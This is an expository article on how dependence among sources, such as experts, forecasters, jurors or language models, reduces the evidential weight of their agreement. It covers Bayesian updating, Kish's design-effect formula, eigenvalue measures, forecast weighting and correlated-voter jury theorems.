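# Estimating the effective number of independent sources behind an apparent consensus

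## What makes sources independent, and why does it matter?

The effective number of independent sources measures how much evidence an agreement provides. It is the number of independent, equally good sources that would give as much information, for a stated purpose, as the dependent sources at hand. Ten studies that draw on overlapping data may amount to three studies, and ten newspaper stories that paraphrase one press release may amount to one. Climate scientists, voting theorists and meta-analysts (statisticians who pool the results of many studies) have had to estimate this number, and AI researchers now must do so when they combine the verdicts of several language models. Any estimate depends on what "independent" means, and the everyday sense, that nobody copied anybody, is too narrow.

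Suppose ten reports all answer "yes" when asked if a bridge is safe, and each comes from a source that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. Under Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the strength of a report is the probability of a "yes" if the bridge is safe, divided by the probability of a "yes" if it is not. For one such source, this ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A reader who starts at even odds and sees one report arrives at odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% probability that the bridge is safe.

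If the ten sources are independent, the reader can multiply by 7/3 ten times, which gives odds of about 4,800 to 1. If the ten reports go back to three distinct origins, the reader can multiply only three times, and the odds are about 13 to 1. If nine of the sources copied the tenth, the odds are still 7 to 3. The ten reports may look the same in all three cases, but the difference can decide what the reader does. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against the bridge being safe should think it probably safe after ten independent reports, but after three should still hold odds of nearly 80 to 1 against it.

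### Independence given the truth

The repeated multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one source's answer doesn't help you predict another's. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) states this as two conditions: learning that one person believes a claim must not change the probability that the other does, given that the claim is true, and the same must hold given that it is false.

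A simpler definition of independence, that one source's answer gives no information about another's, fails for good sources because their answers all depend on the facts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of a trial. When a competent juror concludes that the defendant is guilty, this raises the probability that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that a second competent juror will conclude the same.

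The rate of agreement is a poor measure of dependence because accurate sources agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two sources that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions (both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%). Two such sources that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. A pair that is right only 70% of the time each could also agree on 82% of questions because of something the two share, but they would then be wrong together on 21%. A joint "yes" from this pair multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by about 3, while a joint "yes" from the independent 90% pair multiplies them by 81, even though both pairs agree equally often. A better measure of dependence is the error correlation, ρ, which summarises how far the sources err together. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, and for the weaker pair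 it is about 0.57.

Whether dependence leads experts to agree more on true or false hypotheses also matters. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argued in 2020 that, other things being equal, a hypothesis is more likely to be true when the experts who agree on it are more independent. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that Dellsén's proof depends on assuming that more and less independent groups of experts are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Less independent experts agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must be on false hypotheses. If instead the two groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the result reverses.

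Two smoke alarms can illustrate Wright's reversal. Suppose they tend to miss the same slow fires, but their false alarms are independent. With the figures used above, both ring in 61% of fires and in 9% of cases without fire, so hearing both multiplies the odds of fire by nearly 7, compared with 5.4 for two fully independent alarms of the same quality. But when both stay silent, they give weaker evidence that there is no fire than independent alarms would. A consensus is weaker evidence when its sources tend to err together in the direction of that consensus.

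### Copying, shared evidence and shared method

The most obvious way sources become dependent is by copying. In Barnett's example, a student who cannot solve a logic problem peeks at the papers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. The majority seems a reason to side with Beth and Chad until the student learns that Chad copied from Beth. Copying also happens on a larger scale. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites an analysis of blogs that deny climate change, in which more than 80% relied on a single person's claims about polar bears. Each newcomer may also copy those who came before, which economists call an information cascade.

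Sources can also depend on each other without any contact, through shared evidence. Two doctors in different cities read the same X-ray, which a technician has labeled with the wrong patient's name. Both read it carefully and reach the wrong diagnosis. More doctors would guard against a careless reading, but no number of doctors looking at that image would correct the label.

Dependence is hardest to see when it comes from a shared method or shared training. Ten bathroom scales that a factory calibrated two kilograms too high will all give the same wrong weight for anyone who steps on them. Barnett gives an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by the bird's head movements, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male.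 Barnett argues that an onlooker should be evenly divided, because one of the two methods has failed on this bird and nothing suggests which. Without Dawn, the millions would together justify 90% confidence that the bird is male, the same as one of them would alone. Each of them may have discovered the method independently, so asking who had talked to whom would not reveal the dependence. Wright similarly argues that ten identical experts who each decide for themselves resemble one expert who checks the same evidence ten times.

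The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that if two things tend to occur together and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once all their common causes are taken into account. Shared evidence and shared method are common causes of sources' opinions. The truth is also a common cause when those opinions are well founded. If it is the only one, and the sources do not influence each other, their opinions are independent conditional on the truth.

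The truth is usually not the only common cause of people's opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Even for someone who knows that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes it likelier that the sun is shining, and so that the next juror will acquit too. Only someone who knows both the truth and the weather learns nothing about one juror's vote from another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann also use networks of such causes to sort out the assumptions behind theorems about juries. Reichenbach's principle does not cover copying, because a copied opinion is directly affected by the original.

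A list of the causes that sources share shows where their errors might coincide, but not how often they do. Sharing a room's temperature probably reduces jurors' independence very little, while relying on the same mistaken witness may leave them with almost none. Estimating the size of the effect requires data about errors or an argument about how each cause works.

### Does a follower add anything?

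Philosophers have concentrated on the extreme case, in which one expert believes something because another does. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it is reasonable to side with the more numerous camp. Goldman's test case is a guru whose followers accept whatever the guru believes. Let H be the claim, X the event that the leader believes it and Y the event that the follower believes it. The value of hearing both is then a product of two ratios:

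P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

The first ratio measures the evidence from the leader's opinion alone. A blind follower is certain to agree with the leader whether H is true or false, so the second ratio is 1/1, and any number of such followers adds no further evidence.

Goldman then shows that a follower who goes along with the leader only some of the time, say 80% or 40%, still adds no evidence if the percentage is the same when the leader is right as when the leader is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett gives the example of a student who rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on any number from one to five, and writes down the opposite on a six. Nobody could predict this student's answers with certainty, and they will be right more often than not if Beth is reliable, but they add no evidence for someone who has already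 seen Beth's answers.

A source can therefore be accurate without adding anything to what others have said. Barnett describes a student who asks three reliable friends, each working alone, and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right 70% of the time, the student is right 78% of the time, more often than any one friend, but adds nothing for a reader who already knows the friends' answers. Goldman concludes that a small camp can outweigh a large one when its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not think that this alone entitled a layperson to believe them.

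Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that wholly dependent opinions never add anything, and gives a qualified defence of weighing a view by how many people hold it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the dispute, explain Coady's reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. Sensible local people expect a cold day only because this forecaster predicts one. They may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting. A newcomer who sees that they trust this forecaster learns something about the forecaster's record, and so has more reason to expect a cold day.

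In a 2013 reply, as Barnett recounts it, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes a follower who parrots a source from one who relies on it "autonomously" by assessing its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing the claim with what the follower already believes. An autonomous follower would have objected to at least some errors, so the absence of an objection is evidence for the claim. The parrot's opinion is worthless, but Lackey thinks this is because the parrot is irrational and not the expert's equal, which requires no special principle about dependence.

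The two sides disagree less than they seem to about followers who check the claim itself. Goldman had already allowed that an expert adds evidence by hearing the leader's reasons, thinking of objections the leader missed, and answering them. Barnett supposes that Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting a mistake. If Beth is right 70% of the time and Chad never spoils a correct answer, the second ratio in Goldman's formula is 1 divided by 0.5, and their agreement supports the answer by 4.7 to 1. The ratio is 2.3 to 1 for Beth alone and 5.4 to 1 for Beth with a fully independent colleague. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of independent sources add up, Chad therefore counts as about four-fifths of an independent source.

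The harder case is a follower who checks the leader's reliability but not the claim. For Barnett, the value of this follower's agreement depends on what the outsider already knows. If the outsider does not know whether Chad judged Beth to be reliable, Chad's agreement reveals that he did, which is some evidence for Beth's answer. If the outsider already knows this, the agreement adds nothing, because Chad's judgement would support Beth's answer just as well if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

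An example shows how much such vetting can achieve. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time, which makes 70% on average. Each follower always endorses a good source, endorses a guesser half the time, and otherwise stays silent. One endorsement raises the odds that the leader is right from 7 to 3 to about 3.3 to 1. Nine endorsements, each based on a separate assessment of the leader, raise them to 8.9 to 1. Further endorsements cannot raise them past 9 to 1, because the outsider is already almost certain that the leader is a good source, and a good source is still wrong one time in ten.

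Coady and Lackey are right that many real followers do not fit Goldman's definition, and that a count of endorsements may carry information. But Goldman's result still holds for any follower who fits the definition. In Barnett's chicken example, every one of the millions is rational and competent, yet their verdicts count as one. This is evidence against Lackey's suggestion that one can do without a principle about dependence. Where followers have examined only the leader's credentials, ten agreeing sources give far less than the 4,800 to 1 that ten independent sources would.

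### How people count sources

Psychologists have tested whether people make these distinctions without prompting. Yousif and colleagues ran five experiments, each with 240 American participants recruited online and divided equally among three conditions. In the first experiment, participants in the "true consensus" condition read four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would continue to improve and one predicting that it would not. Each article cited a different expert. In the "false consensus" condition, all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A "no consensus" group read one article on each side. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the economy would continue to improve.

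True consensus raised confidence by 15 points over no consensus and false consensus raised it by 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. Inattention does not explain the result, because participants picked the cited experts from a list at well above chance, and those who identified every expert correctly showed the same pattern.

The effect persisted through several changes to the experiment. When the articles were replaced with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, all built from the same six facts, the gap between true and false consensus was 1 point. When participants had to name the sources before giving their rating, the gap was 3 points, although an analysis that left out the most extreme fifth of ratings at each end suggested that people discounted the repeated source a little. In the fourth experiment, the researchers first asked which kind of consensus is more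 believable. Half of the participants chose true consensus, 16% chose false consensus, and a third saw no difference. Those who chose true consensus still did not rate it significantly higher, but that comparison had only about 40 people per condition and showed a gap of about 6 points, so they may have discounted the repeated source modestly.

The outcome changed when the articles reported that students had, or had not, seen a bear on a school campus. False consensus then fell 19 points below true consensus, close to no consensus. People evidently can discount repetition when it is clear that only one person was in a position to know. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that, for economic forecasts, participants may have assumed that several writers cited the same expert because that expert was the most persuasive. This is a form of Coady's argument, and it would justify some extra confidence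 in the repeated expert. It is a weaker defence of trusting one expert as much as four, since writers who cite four different experts presumably chose them with some care too.

Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, ask when agreement is a good sign. They simulated large populations of informants who differed in competence and sorted them into small groups. Some informants estimated a number between 1,000 and 2,000, and others chose among a few options. In every version, groups whose answers lay closer together were more accurate. These groups also tended to be more competent, though that link ranged from very weak to very strong depending on how competence varied in the population. The simulated informants were independent by design, and those who gave numbers had no shared bias, because each one's estimates scattered around the correct value. The result therefore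 applies only where someone has already ruled out a common cause of error, since informants who all lean the same way will also give answers that lie close together.

In six experiments with 1,197 British participants in total, Pfänder and colleagues found that when informants' answers converge, people infer that the answers are accurate and the informants competent, even if they know nothing about the informants or the difficulty of the task. To test whether people account for dependence, the researchers told participants in one experiment that some informants had discussed the question with each other, and in two others that some had an incentive to give the same answer. Participants drew weaker inferences when the informants were systematically biased. As in the bear example, the reason to doubt the agreement was easy to see.

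## How is the effective number of sources calculated?

Statisticians measure dependence by calculating how many independent sources would give an average as precise as that of the dependent sources. The calculation is simplest when the sources estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation.

Suppose that n sources are right on average and equally accurate. Each one's errors have the same variance, σ², which is the average of the squared error. The error of their average is the sum of the n errors, divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n squared errors, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of one source's error with another's. If the sources err independently, the products average zero, because positive and negative ones cancel out. If the errors have correlation ρ, each product averages ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore

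σ² × [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent sources has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with an error correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 10/1.9, or 5.3, independent sources. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 10/3.7, or 2.7.

Each added source raises the effective number by less than the one before. A source's error has a part shared by all the sources, with variance ρσ², and a part unique to that source, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over more sources shrinks the unique part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. This limit is 10 for a correlation of 0.1 and 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3, going from ten sources to twenty raises the effective number only from 2.7 to 3.0.

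The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is called the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965 for sample surveys. Interviewers save on travel by questioning many people in the same village, but neighbours resemble each other, so fifty interviews in one village provide less information about a country than fifty spread across it. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, by Kish, Groves and Krotki, calculates design effects for eight surveys in five countries. In one example, a variable has a correlation of 0.10 within clusters of fifty people. The design effect is 5.9, so each cluster is worth about 8.5 independent interviews. If the correlation is 0.01, each cluster is worth 34.

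Kish and colleagues found that correlations could differ a hundredfold between variables in the same survey. A survey therefore has no single effective size, and United Nations survey guidance likewise ties each design effect to a particular estimate. The same holds for a group of experts, whose answers may be nearly independent on one kind of question and nearly identical on another. Kish and colleagues also advise carrying the correlation ρ from one survey to the next, rather than the design effect, because the design effect changes with cluster size.

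Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied this reasoning to experts. They mainly studied errors that follow a joint normal distribution, and showed that a set of dependent sources with such errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on that number "tend to be remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that the equivalent number can sometimes be calculated exactly and sometimes only bounded.

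Studies of real forecasts show similarly fast diminishing returns. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 publications, describes Clemen and Guerard's analysis of gross national product forecasts. Adding one econometric forecast for the current quarter to a simple extrapolation of past figures helped, but obtaining a second did not seem worthwhile. In another study in the review, Libby and Blashfield found that most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the first two or three forecasts. More recently, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) discusses Kish's formula for averages of language models' estimates.

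### Measures based on eigenvalues

If the sources are equally accurate and equally weighted, the formula also works when some pairs are more correlated than others, with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs. But the same average can describe a group in which all the sources are mildly correlated or one that contains a few exact copies. Researchers describe the pattern using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table that lists the correlation of every source with every other.

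Eigenvalues are easiest to picture with two sources. Each question is a point on a graph, with the first source's error on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical, both scaled to a variance of 1. The points form a round cloud if the errors are unrelated, and the cloud stretches along the diagonal if they are positively correlated. The eigenvalues are the variances of the cloud along its longest direction and at right angles to it. For a correlation of 0.6, they are 1.6 and 0.4. Ten sources have ten eigenvalues, which add up to 10. All of them are 1 if the sources are independent, while identical sources give one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0.

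Del Giudice's tutorial *Effective Dimensionality* (2020) describes several ways to turn the eigenvalues into an effective number. One is the participation ratio, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Kirkpatrick proposed a simpler measure in 2009, which divides the sum of the eigenvalues, here n, by the largest one. Del Giudice considers this measure too insensitive for most purposes because it ignores every eigenvalue but the largest. He prefers one based on entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the directions.

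These measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose there are ten equally accurate sources, each with an error variance of 1. Eight are exact copies of each other, and the other two are independent of them and of one another.

In an equal-weight average, the copied error counts eight times and the other two errors count once each. The variance is (64 + 1 + 1)/100, or 0.66, so the average is equivalent to 1/0.66, or about 1.5, independent sources. The basic formula gives the same answer with an average correlation of 0.62, since 28 of the 45 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0.

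The eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, followed by seven zeros. The participation ratio is 100/66, again 1.5, and dividing by the largest eigenvalue gives 10/8, or 1.25. But someone who knows which eight sources are copies can give those eight a combined weight of one third, and give each of the other two sources one third. This weighted average is worth 3 independent sources, twice as many as the plain average. The seven redundant copies make the plain average worse because they reduce the weight on each independent source from one third to one tenth.

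The table compares these results with those for ten sources in which every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

| Measure | Eight copies and two independent sources | Ten sources, every ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| n divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Entropy measure | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Best weighted average | 3 | 2.7 |

The effective number thus depends on how one combines the sources, and an eigenvalue measure need not match any way of combining them. In the right-hand column, no weighting can do better than 2.7, because the sources are interchangeable, yet the participation ratio is 5.5. The ratio is higher because it counts all ten directions in which the errors vary, including nine in which they cancel in the average. Only the direction in which all the sources err together makes the average wrong. For equally correlated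 sources, the participation ratio is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²), with a ceiling of 1/ρ². At a correlation of 0.3, this ceiling is 11, compared with 3.3 for the average.

The participation ratio also treats negative correlation as redundancy, because it squares every correlation. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 tend to err in opposite directions, so their average is as precise as that of four independent sources, but their participation ratio is only 1.6.

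Readers therefore need to know which measure produced an "effective number". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 by Kish's formula and 2.16 by eigenvalues for nine language models, but a participation ratio calculated from the same correlations would be about 3.9.

Another weakness of eigenvalue measures is that they underestimate the effective number when the sources are tested on few questions. Chance alone makes some independent sources look correlated, which spreads the eigenvalues apart and lowers the result. Ten independent sources tested on twenty questions would typically have a participation ratio of about 7. Del Giudice recommends correcting the eigenvalues for this bias, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) propose a corrected version of the participation ratio.

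### When one source is better than another

If sources differ in accuracy, equal weights are no longer the obvious choice, and a higher correlation does not always mean less information. Suppose thermometer A hangs under a tree and thermometer B in full sun. After calibration, both are right on average, but they still read too high in bright hours and too low in dull ones. A's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 degree, and B's of 2 degrees.

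Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate a formula from 1969 for the weights that make a combination of two forecasts as precise as possible. When the weights must add up to 1, B's weight is

(σA² − ρσAσB) / (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

If the errors are unrelated, B gets a weight of 0.2, and the best combination is worth 1.25 thermometers like A. As the correlation between the errors rises to 0.5, B's weight and contribution fall to zero. Above 0.5, B becomes useful again, with a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8, the best combination is four thirds of A's reading minus one third of B's, and it is again worth 1.25 thermometers like A. At 0.95, the best combination is worth 3.1.

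If A reads 21 degrees, B reads 22, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate is 20.7, below both readings. B usually errs in the same direction as A but by more. Since B is above A, both are probably too high, and the gap between them suggests by how much. Radchenko and colleagues explain negative weights in this way, as a correction for errors that the forecasts share. With two sources, a negative weight appears when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, so it cannot appear when the two are equally accurate.

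Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explain Clemen and Winkler's results geometrically. They call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes. Their explanation uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. If the sources' errors are independent, an error that shifts every source by one unit is unusual and lies far out in the cloud. If the errors are positively correlated and similar in size, the cloud stretches towards that point and the shift is unremarkable. The squared Mahalanobis distance of this shift equals the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the best weighted average.

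The same geometry explains the thermometer example. B's errors tend to be about twice A's, so at high correlations the cloud of errors narrows around a line in that direction. A shift of one degree in both thermometers lies off this line, at a large Mahalanobis distance, so the two readings together can reveal it. At a perfect correlation the cloud has no width, and doubling A's reading and subtracting B's would give the exact temperature. Morrison and Schmittlein warn that the formula gives "bizarre results" as the errors approach this condition.

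In practice, nobody knows the correlation exactly. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) point out that the formula is optimal only for someone who knows the variances and correlations, which forecasters usually have to estimate from past forecasts. If someone believes that the thermometers' correlation is 0.95 when it is really 0.8, they will use weights of 1.75 and −0.75. They would think the combination as informative as three thermometers, but its variance is 1.11, which is worse than that of thermometer A alone.

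According to Clemen's review, Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly for combining forecasts, and Winkler and Makridakis later confirmed that it is usually better to ignore correlations when setting weights. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* attributes much of this poor performance to unstable estimates of the weights. A simulation by Bunn and Topping, also in Clemen's review, found that assuming independence improved the combined forecast when there were fewer than thirty past observations, correlations were positive and the forecasts were roughly equally accurate.

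Negative weights can still be useful if their size is limited. Radchenko and colleagues limited how negative a weight could become when they combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. With the best limit, the combined forecasts improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

It may therefore be sensible to ignore correlations when choosing weights, but not when judging how far to trust the result. An equal-weight average of ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 may be the best available, but it is equivalent to only 2.7 independent forecasts.

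### Where the correlation comes from

When there are too few past errors to measure ρ, it may be possible to work it out from what the sources share. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions, about both quantities and yes-or-no events, are dependent because they have seen some of the same information.

Suppose two doctors each estimate the average recovery time from an operation using ten patients, five of whom they share. If patients' recovery times vary independently, half of the variance in each doctor's estimate comes from the shared patients, so the error correlation is 0.5. The average of the two estimates is therefore worth 2/1.5, or 1.33 independent doctors, which corresponds to 13.3 patients. This is less than the fifteen different patients they saw because the average counts the five shared patients twice. With access to the records, counting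 each patient once gives an estimate worth all fifteen patients, or 1.5 doctors. Meta-analysts face a similar overlap when studies share participants.

Experts' opinions can also be correlated when they look at different evidence. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models judges who each combine several cues, or pieces of evidence, into an opinion. A central factor in the correlation between two judges is how strongly the cues are correlated with each other. The other factors are how many cues there are, how far the judges differentiate between them, what weights they give them, and how reliably they apply those weights.

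Suppose one estate agent values houses by floor area and another by the number of rooms. Their valuations will rise and fall together because large houses tend to have more rooms. If a large house has a rotten roof, both agents will overvalue it even though they relied on different facts. Giving experts different evidence therefore does less to make them independent when the pieces of evidence are closely related.

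Broomell and Budescu's model concerns the correlation between judgements. Like a rate of agreement, this correlation partly reflects the truth, so it cannot be used directly in the effective-number formula. For example, if true house prices vary as much as each agent's errors do, and the errors are unrelated, the agents' valuations still have a correlation of 0.5. Putting that figure into the formula would reduce two independent sources to 1.33.

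### What the number leaves out

The formula measures how much the average scatters, so it does not account for a bias that all sources share. Correlation describes how errors vary around their means, and a constant error does not affect it. The ten miscalibrated bathroom scales, which all read two kilograms too high, may have uncorrelated errors, in which case the formula counts them as ten sources. If each scale's random error has a standard deviation of one kilogram, the random error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.3 kilograms, but the average is still biased by two kilograms. A single scale with the same random error and no bias would be a better guide than all ten.

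Survey statisticians make the same distinction. In his foreword to the study by Kish and colleagues, Maurice Kendall notes that inaccurate answers and incomplete coverage affect even a full census and may matter as much as sampling errors, but he leaves them aside as a separate subject. A shared error counts towards ρ only if it varies from question to question. If a faulty textbook leads its readers to overestimate some quantities and underestimate others, testing them on enough of those quantities will reveal the correlation. If it makes them overestimate everything by the same amount, the error won't affect the correlation and can be detected only by comparing their average answer with the truth.

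Even where ρ captures the dependence, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the effective number of sources. A hundred sources are equivalent to about 34 independent ones if ρ is 0.02, and about 9 if it is 0.1. Telling these values apart takes a lot of data, since the correlation between two sources' errors on fifty questions has a standard error of about 0.14. Averaging over many pairs of sources reduces this uncertainty, but by less than it would if the pairs were independent, because they share sources and questions.

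The effective number of sources is not enough to calculate an update with Bayes' rule, because the update also depends on how the correlation between the sources' errors arises. In the earlier example, each of ten reports that a bridge is safe multiplies the odds by 7/3 on its own. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the ten reports amount to 2.7 effective reports. Using 2.7 as the exponent would multiply the odds by 7/3 to the power of 2.7, or about 10, but the correct figure can differ depending on the source of the correlation.

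Two groups of ten sources can have the same accuracy and the same correlation between pairs, yet differ in how strongly their unanimous agreement supports an answer. Consider groups in which each source is right 70% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. If all ten sources repeat a single answer on 30% of questions and answer independently on the rest, they are unanimously right 23% of the time and unanimously wrong 9% of the time, so their agreement multiplies the odds in favor of their answer by only 2.6. If they always answer independently but some questions are harder than others, with the chance of a right answer following a beta distribution, their agreement multiplies the odds by 13. The results differ because the strength of a unanimous verdict depends on how often all ten are wrong together, which the correlation between pairs does not determine.

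Correlation between sources can make a unanimous error far more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all fourteen would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine their answers, they are all wrong on about one in 2,000.

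The effective number does work as an exponent in one special case. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, converts experts' probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and assumes that these follow normal distributions with the same variances and correlations whether or not the event occurs. If the experts are also equally accurate and well calibrated, and the reader starts at even odds, the correct combined log-odds are the experts' average log-odds multiplied by n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Two such experts who give probabilities of 70% and 80% jointly justify 90% if they are independent, but only 76% if their correlation is 0.95.

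Kahn tested the model on groups of up to ten simulated experts who met these assumptions. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as the full model when they were independent. When they were correlated, the accuracy of this approach fell steeply as the correlation or the number of experts increased.

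## What do jury theorems say when votes are correlated?

The effective number of sources describes how precise an average is. For groups that vote, such as juries, expert committees and many panels of AI models, the relevant measure is how often the majority is right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analyzed this for groups choosing between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that the voters are independent given which option is correct, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

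If eleven voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from eleven. Summing this over k from 6 to 11 shows that the majority is right 92% of the time.

If votes are independent and each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 such voters, each right 51% of the time, would produce a wrong majority about once in eight billion decisions. No real electorate is that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the discrepancy to the assumption of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) suggests that one might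 treat theorems that imply such reliability as arguments against their own premises.

### How much correlation can a majority withstand?

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion survives some dependence, provided that the average correlation between voters is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result as a lower bound on the majority's reliability, which depends only on the voters' average competence and on how their votes vary together in pairs. If every voter is right with probability p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the bound simplifies to

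(p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m]

where m is the effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the average correlation falls towards zero as the group grows, m rises without limit and the bound approaches 1. If the correlation stays fixed, m cannot exceed 1/ρ. For a very large group of voters who are each right 70% of the time, the bound is then 95% at a correlation of 0.01 and 39% at 0.3.

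These are worst cases, and the true reliability may be much higher. For eleven independent voters the bound is 68%, although their majority is right 92% of the time. The bound is loose because correlations between pairs do not determine how often a majority errs. The two groups described earlier have the same accuracy (70%) and the same correlation between pairs (0.3), but their majorities are not equally reliable. When the groups are very large, the majority is right 91% of the time in the group whose members sometimes all repeat a single answer. It is right only 77% of the time in the group that faces questions of varying difficulty, because most sources get the hardest 23% of questions wrong. Yet unanimity is stronger evidence in this second group, as calculated earlier.

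Negative correlation between votes makes a majority more likely to be right. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a bare majority is right on every question, with every such majority equally likely. If the group has eleven members, each is right 55% of the time, but the majority is always right. The majority of eleven equally accurate independent voters would be right 62% of the time.

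*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends Ladha's condition to many voting rules, including rules for choosing among several options and for averaging numerical estimates. With a suitable rule, a very large group will almost certainly reach the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. (Covariance is correlation before adjusting for how much each vote varies.) Pivato shows that voters who influence each other through a social network can meet this condition if the network is not too densely connected. The condition can also hold when voters discuss the question, as long as nobody is too influential.

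For example, suppose each voter's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of ten friends and are unrelated to everyone else's. The effective number of voters is then one sixth of the actual number, or 167 for a thousand voters and about 167,000 for a million, so the group still improves with size. A newspaper that all million voters read is a bigger problem because it can correlate the errors of every pair.

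Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled such an influence in 1989 as an opinion leader. Each voter adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise relies on a private judgement. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into correlation coefficients. The leader links two votes only when both voters follow, which happens with probability π². If the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is therefore

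ρ = π²

If voters follow the leader a quarter of the time, their votes have a correlation of only about 0.06. For a correlation of 0.3, they would have to follow the leader 55% of the time.

Karge also restates a condition under which a large group's probability of being correct still approaches 1. The condition is that π is below Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which voters judging for themselves favour the correct option over any other. With two options and voters who are right 70% of the time, Δ is 0.4 and the threshold for π is 0.29, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08.

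At the threshold, when the leader is wrong, the leader's followers and the voters who err on their own make up half of the group. Only voters who judge for themselves can then be right, so the share of correct votes is about (1 − π) × 0.7. At π = 0.25 this share is 52.5%, and a large enough group will outvote the leader. At π = 0.3 it is 49%, so a large group errs whenever the leader does, and its majority is right only 70% of the time. The difference is small in a group of eleven, whose majority is right 86% of the time at π = 0.25 and 83% at π = 0.3. The 1/ρ ceiling on the effective number evidently does not apply to majority votes. At π = 0.25 an average is never worth more than 16 independent sources, but the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

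If the voters differ in competence, the covariance between any two votes is still the same, because it depends only on π and the leader's competence. But the correlation differs from pair to pair. Karge concludes that no single value of ρ can describe such a group.

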